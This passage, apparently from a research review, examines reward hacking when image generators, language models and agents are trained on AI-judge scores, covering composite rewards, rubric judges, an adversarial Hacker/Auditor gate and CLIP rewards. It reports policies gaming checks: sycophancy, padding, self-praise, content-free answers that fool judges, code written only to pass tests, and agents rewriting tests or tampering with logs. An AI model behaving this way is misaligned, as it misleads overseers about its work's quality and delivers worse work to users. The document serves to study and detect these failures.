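Votes on the same pair are not independent. If three people judge each of 100 pairs and their votes correlate at 0.4, the 300 votes carry as much information as about 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 167 independent votes. Adding prompts therefore provides more information than adding raters. In the study by Ba and colleagues, ten annotators covered 300 prompts. Counting each prompt once gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so their best model's 70.9% win rate over the untrained one is clearly above chance, while another model's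 56.2% is only just distinguishable from it.

A small panel can measure a few pictures precisely. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), 12 people rated 30 pictures, and the reliability of their average was 0.978, compared with 0.784 for a single rater. But precise ratings of those 30 pictures reveal little about the generator's other output. A panel that finds no extra limbs in 60 pictures still can't rule out that 5% of the generator's pictures have them. A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good either, since a 50% win rate over 100 comparisons is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

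Small panels of people are best at catching and describing large failures. Three people looking at a page of samples can notice that every animal now stands in the same sunlight, which no scorer would detect unless someone had built it to.

How researchers run the panel also matters. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed the field and found problems with reliability and transparency. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) sensibly has raters judge text accuracy and visual quality separately, but its authors were the only raters and may have recognised their own model's style. Large collections of votes now exist, such as the roughly 5 million used to train the Arena reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, but votes used to train a reward model can't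 also serve as an independent check on it.

### Setting up the check

Which judges to hold out depends on the reward. For a policy trained on PickScore, HPSv2 adds little as a held-out judge. A question-answering VLM can check whether pictures match the prompt, a judge built to find defects can check anatomy and structure, and a diversity measure can compare the pictures generated for each prompt. If the reward is a depth estimator, the held-out judges should include a second depth estimator with different training, as in the LoGo experiments. One more judge should stay unused until the final checkpoint has been chosen, as GPT-4o did in Hong and colleagues' work.

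Checks need to be frequent early in training. Most of the diversity loss described above happened in the first 30 steps, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a run on HPSv2 whose images became severely oversaturated at around step 160 while its reward kept rising. A check every 500 steps would have missed both. Step counts depend on the learning rate and batch size, so checking each time the training score has risen by a set amount is safer. Each check should use the same prompts and random seeds, with about four pictures per prompt, and someone should look at the pictures.

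With the held-out scores plotted against the training score, these are the patterns to look for:

| Pattern as the training score rises | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Unrelated judges rise more slowly | ordinary noise in the reward; keep going |
| Unrelated judges level off | nothing left to gain, or the start of an exploit; inspect samples |
| Unrelated judges rise, then fall | probable exploit; return to a checkpoint before the peak |
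| Related judges rise, unrelated ones fall | probable exploit of a shared bias |
| All quality scores rise, diversity falls | collapse onto a few pictures |

A falling held-out score is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove damage, since a preference scorer may rate plainer colours lower. The human comparisons are most useful here, between the untrained model, the version at the held-out peak and the last version. If people prefer the peak version to the last, training went on too long. If they prefer the untrained model to the last, the run meets the stricter definition of reward hacking.

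## Composite AI-feedback rewards for language models and agents

Developers also train language models and agents on scores from AI judges, often several at once. Some failures result from how the scores are combined, and the arithmetic is the same whether the policy produces pictures, text or movements.

### Weight times spread

Under GRPO, a scorer's influence on the update depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores within a group of outputs. A scorer that gives every output in the group the same score therefore has no effect, whatever its weight.

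| Scorer | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Share of the sum | Correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 20% | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 60% | 0.90 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 20% | 0.30 |

Scorer A has half the weight but much less influence than B. The last column uses a theorem from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*:

$$\text{corr}(R_i, \hat A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\, \sigma_i}$$

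Here $R_i$ is scorer $i$'s weighted score, $\sigma_i$ is its spread, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the total. If the scorers are uncorrelated, as the table assumes, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i / \sigma$.

The shares change during training. If the policy masters B's task and B's spread falls to 0.01, B's share drops to 13% and the other two rise to 43% each. A newly discovered trick increases the share of the score it inflates. Suppose a quarter of the outputs in a group contain something that raises A's score by 0.3. A's spread jumps from 0.02 to about 0.13, and its weighted spread becomes larger than B's and C's combined, so A's scores dominate the update just as they become unreliable.

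A large spread can also be noise. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 options with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly from the two less noisy rewards or failed to learn from them, although they were the most informative.

They then trained small language models to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other measured how easy the Japanese text was to read. In the run they plotted, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by not writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations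 to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

*MO-GRPO* addresses this by dividing each scorer's deviations by that scorer's own spread before adding them, so that uncorrelated scorers have equal influence. With this change, Llama's accuracy was 0.66, its readability 0.69, and its win rate 68.8%. The win rates need some caution, because with Qwen2.5-3B neither reward moved by more than 0.01, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations 88.8% of the time. Its preference therefore depended on something that neither reward measures.

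*GDPO* (2026) recommends separate normalisation for a different reason. Suppose a model writes two answers and two scorers each give 0 or 1. GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Normalising each scorer separately makes the gap between the advantages twice as large in the second case. GRPO's divisor comes from the sum of the rewards' variances and covariances. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one large-scale reward accounts for about 91% of that sum, so it largely determines how much the other rewards' contributions shrink.

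Normalising each scorer's rewards separately limits how far one exploited scorer can dominate, but it treats exploits and real improvements alike. It also gives full weight to a scorer whose differences are tiny and meaningless. GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes the same problem with a single scorer.

### Averages, minimums and products

In a hypothetical case with three scorers that rate outputs from 0 to 1, an honest output gets 0.7 from each. One exploit gets 0.45, 1.0 and 0.7. A better exploit fools all three and gets 0.95 from each.

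| Rule | Honest | Exploit | Fools all three | Cost in learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.95 | none, but one high score can make up for a low one |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.95 | only the lowest score counts |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.86 | one low score makes gains elsewhere nearly worthless |
| Average, each score capped at 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | real improvement above the cap earns nothing |
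| Average, but 0 if any score is below 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.95 | an output that nearly passes earns nothing |

Only the average ranks the first exploit above the honest output. The exploit loses narrowly under the product. If its lowest score were 0.50 instead of 0.45, its product would be 0.35 and it would win. None of the rules stops the exploit that fools all three scorers, just as disagreement among scorers can't reveal an error they all share.

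Taking the minimum also requires the scores to be on comparable scales. CLIP's cosine similarity is only about 0.3 even for a good match, so if the other two scorers usually give 0.7, CLIP's score will nearly always be the lowest and the others will have little influence.

A reward cap works best near the score of good real examples. In the case of the artificial picture that matched ten painting titles, no real painting scored above 0.33, so a cap at that score would have removed the reward for scoring higher.

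A gate gives no reward unless an output passes some check, which can stop learning when passes are rare. If 2% of outputs pass, 72% of groups of 16 outputs contain no pass. Every output in such a group gets zero reward, so every advantage is also zero. At a pass rate of 10%, this happens in 19% of groups.

A constraint maximises one score while keeping the average of another above a floor $c$. A common way to do this is to train on

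$$r_1 + \lambda\,(r_2 - c)$$

and to raise $\lambda$ while the average of $r_2$ is below the floor and lower it towards zero otherwise. This avoids the gate's all-or-nothing problem, but the policy has no reason to improve $r_2$ beyond the floor. Because the floor applies to an average, good outputs can also make up for exploits.

### A gate that learns to recognise exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a gate for language models. It starts with a frozen reward model and trains two other models against each other. The Hacker is a language model trained to earn high reward without being detected. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. It learns from answers that people preferred and from Hacker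 answers that score suspiciously high.

They then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severe the gate is. The Auditor scored genuine answers 0.89 on average and exploits 0.21, although the reward model gave both groups about 0.9. With $\gamma = 2$, the Auditor's averages become multipliers of 0.79 and 0.04. The formula assumes positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a fraction would raise it toward zero.

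Beigi and colleagues tested the gate on three problems: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code written to pass its tests without solving the problem. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The ordinary training in the second row used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Passed held-out tests |
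|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary training | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor as gate | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

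The gate reduced all three problems the most, with almost no loss of usefulness. The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, since both methods learned from the Hacker's answers. Even with the gate, code gaming was nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

The gate also distorts the rewards of genuine answers. In the sycophancy task, the rank correlation between these rewards before and after gating was only 0.58, so the policy got a much less accurate signal about which genuine answers were best. Increasing the gate's severity helped up to $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy and length and $\gamma = 3$ for code. Above those values, the gate suppressed genuine answers too much.

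An Auditor may not recognise a kind of exploit it hasn't seen. Auditors trained on sycophancy and length detected code gaming with accuracies of 0.58 and 0.55, respectively, where guessing would score 0.5. The Hacker's exploits generalised more readily, as training it only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. The Auditor also stays frozen while the policy trains, so the policy could learn to evade it in a long enough run. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor should hold up because the Hacker had already tried hard to evade it.

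### Rubrics marked by a language model

Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer that a program can check. Developers often write a list of criteria for each question, called a rubric, and have an LLM judge (a large language model used as a scorer) decide which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. A rubric is therefore a composite reward, but a single judge usually marks every criterion, so one weakness in that judge can affect all of them.

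In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria the policy had newly gained credit for, and counted a credit as wrong if all three models on an outside panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected it.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
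|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medicine, 76% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The panel is made up of AI judges, but each agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

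Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted a passage that was merely on the right topic. These look like general difficulties in grading with rubrics, so adding another LLM judge might not remove them.

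A second problem remained even with the strong judge. When comparing medical answers, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The detector that gives full marks to a bird with three wings similarly fails to penalise unwanted content. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the untrained model's shorter ones is fairly convincing. The link to the rubric weights is only a correlation, and no run used a rubric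 with more penalties.

The paper also describes a warning sign that requires no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the paper measures how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judges' scores kept rising to the end.

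### Planting a bias on purpose

With ordinary judges, it's hard to tell when reward hacking begins or what causes it, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known error to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format.

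Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when answers with the feature already tended to be better than those without it. Similarly, training image generators on scores alone can reinforce only what already appears in some samples.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. If a share $p$ of the answers in a group earns the bonus, the bonus has a weighted spread of

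$$0.5\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.07 when 2% of answers have the feature and 0.25 when half do. The bonus therefore pulls harder as the trick becomes more common, until most answers have it. The exception was the format feature, which the small model had trouble producing even when asked directly.

On a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the three models that had learned to exploit a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the model that learned self-praise fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the other two exploiting models finished slightly above their starting point. By these tests, four of the six runs meet the stricter definition of reward hacking. A planted bonus this large is useful for studying how hacking develops, but is of little use for estimating how often hacking happens with ordinary judges.

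### Changing the rubric during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a one-line code fix that ignores a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more expensive model, checked the results. Without the repair, the medical run followed the familiar gold-judge curve. The checking score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives the average checking score over steps 400 to 600.

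| Policy size | Medicine: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria helped in nearly every case, but mostly by slowing the decline. In the 8B science runs, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The full-rubric run peaked at 67.5, so stopping it there would have helped more than dropping criteria. Finding the peak requires a second judge, but that judge only has to score an occasional sample.

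Many rubrics contain overlapping criteria, which makes random dropping less effective. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which improved the checking score further.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts. It simulates how a policy might exploit the rubric, then changes the criteria to catch the flaws the simulation exposes. Rubrics that adapt during training, by contrast, can respond only to tricks the policy has already learned.

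### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges are harder to exploit if they write out their reasoning before giving a score. In place of people, the study used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to label the training data for smaller judges and to grade the policies trained with those judges.

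Every policy trained against a judge that gave a score directly was hacking the reward by the end of training. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but never prevented it. A KL penalty and a rubric for the judge also failed to prevent it.

With reasoning judges, the grades given by the large model kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found it had learned to write content-free answers that judges accepted as good. Rewriting the large model's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop it from approving these answers.

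The same policy, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. It beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing, a higher rate than several far more capable models achieved. It scored 39.1% on harder prompts. Policies built on two Qwen models scored lower, so the result may depend on the starting model.

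Shared origins may explain part of this. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the large model's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses, much as scorers derived from CLIP share CLIP's weaknesses. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had not learned this way fooled only the training judge. Imitation can't explain why policies trained against the imitating judges also fooled GPT-4.1.

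The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how policies trained against them would behave. A 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the large model slightly better than a 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training against the two judges produced completely different policies.

### CLIP as the reward for simulated agents

Frozen vision models can also reward agents that act in a simulated world. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with CLIP as its only source of reward. The simulator draws the humanoid after each movement, and the reward is CLIP's cosine similarity between that picture and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

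A human rater watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the episode. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for putting hands on hips and 0% for crossing the arms and for standing on one leg.

These results are a counterexample to the image studies. Rocamonde and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, where an exploit should be most likely, and in five tasks the agent did what the sentence described. One of the researchers rated the agents, but they published videos of them. They think CLIP can't tell crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, which would be a blind spot. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round.

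The humanoid never learned to kneel when the scorer was one of the three smaller versions of CLIP, but it succeeded every time with the largest. The scorer's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size, so the jump from 0% to 100% would have been hard to predict. Success also depended on how the scene was rendered. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

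They also tested a correction that uses a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). If $s$, $g$ and $b$ are CLIP's vectors for the picture, the goal and the baseline, all scaled to length 1, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\, \text{proj}_L(s) + (1 - \alpha)\, s - g \right\rVert^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L(s)$ is the point closest to $s$ on the line $L$ through $b$ and $g$. At $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. At $\alpha = 1$, only the position along the line counts, so making the picture look more like humanoid robots in general earns nothing. Moving past $g$ along the line lowers the reward again, so the correction also acts as a kind of cap.

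The correction brought the reward closer to human labels for all four versions of CLIP, most of all for the small ones. The success rates above were achieved without it, so it is unclear how much it helps a trained agent.

### When the scorer sees success too early

Some agents need to reach a goal only once, so a single false positive can earn the full reward. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. CLIP compared each image with descriptions of the intended goal and of other goals, and the scores were converted into a probability that the agent had reached the intended one. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the agent got a reward of 1 and the episode ended.

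Even rare errors matter in this set-up because the scorer checks many frames. If it wrongly reports success in 0.1% of frames and the errors are independent, an episode of 500 frames has a 39% chance of ending in an undeserved reward. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but makes the scorer miss more real successes.

The simulator recorded whether the agents had succeeded, which is a better check than a second AI judge. CLIP's reward consistently differed from the true reward, but the two rose together. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, though a longer run might have produced some. Across versions of CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion weights, larger ones made fewer errors on recorded episodes and trained better agents.

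Agents may have more trouble exploiting CLIP than image generators do, because they control so little of the picture. An image generator can change every pixel, but the humanoid can only move its body, and the simulator draws everything else. The humanoid probably can't produce the faint patterns used in adversarial attacks, but it can still adopt a pose that misleads CLIP.

The protection weakens if the agent can change the scorer's input. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists camera-angle tricks among the known exploits of agents, along with rewriting tests and tampering with logs. The humanoid couldn't use a camera trick because Rocamonde and colleagues had fixed the camera in place. An agent on an Android device can type, so it could in principle write the goal on the screen for CLIP to read, though Baumli and colleagues don't report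 any case of this.

### What carries over from pictures to text

A policy that trains long enough against a fixed judge can keep raising its score while the quality of its outputs falls, whether the judge is HPS or GPT-4o-mini. Like perception models, LLM judges also share errors, since judges of different strength credited the same kinds of inadequate answers.

Adversarial noise probably doesn't carry over to text in the same form. An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 without anyone noticing, but words are discrete and can't be changed by such small amounts. The exploits researchers found in text are mostly shortcuts, such as self-praise, padding and disclaimers, that a person can recognise by reading a sample of answers.

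An LLM judge can explain its scores, which makes its mistakes easier to study. Mahmoud and colleagues used such explanations to sort more than 53,000 cases in which credit was wrongly given. But a judge that reads text can also be influenced by the text it is scoring, as happened with the content-free answers. The closest equivalent for images is text within the image that misleads CLIP.

When a program can check a model's answers, no judge model is needed, but the model can still exploit whatever the program doesn't check. Under ordinary training, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 56.9% of Beigi and colleagues' coding tasks. In maths, checking only the final answer misses faulty reasoning that reaches the correct result.

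### Whether larger judges will close the gap

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger vision models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a reward. Their results and those of Baumli and colleagues support this. With the stronger rubric judge, wrong credits also stayed low and stable throughout training. If exploits mostly come from gaps in a judge's knowledge, better judges should allow fewer of them.

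One reply is that even a better judge can't reward qualities it wasn't set up to measure. When the panel judged without the rubric, it still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge. Compared with the weak judge, the strong judge reduced the decline in overall quality by about half in medicine and about four-fifths in science, but didn't eliminate it. Rocamonde and colleagues similarly note that complex tasks are hard to specify in one sentence, and they recommend independent monitoring.

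Size alone doesn't make a judge hard to fool. An 8-billion-parameter policy learned to fool gpt-oss-120b, a model many times larger, and its tricks also worked on GPT-4.1. Neither judge is among the best models of late 2026, so current judges may well do better against that particular exploit.

However, current models still fall short at some of the work that a judge might have to mark. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's real work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65% on average in October. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. These tests didn't measure how well models judge such work, but a model that can't produce work of that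 standard may also have trouble recognising it. A policy trained on its scores could then earn full reward for worse work.
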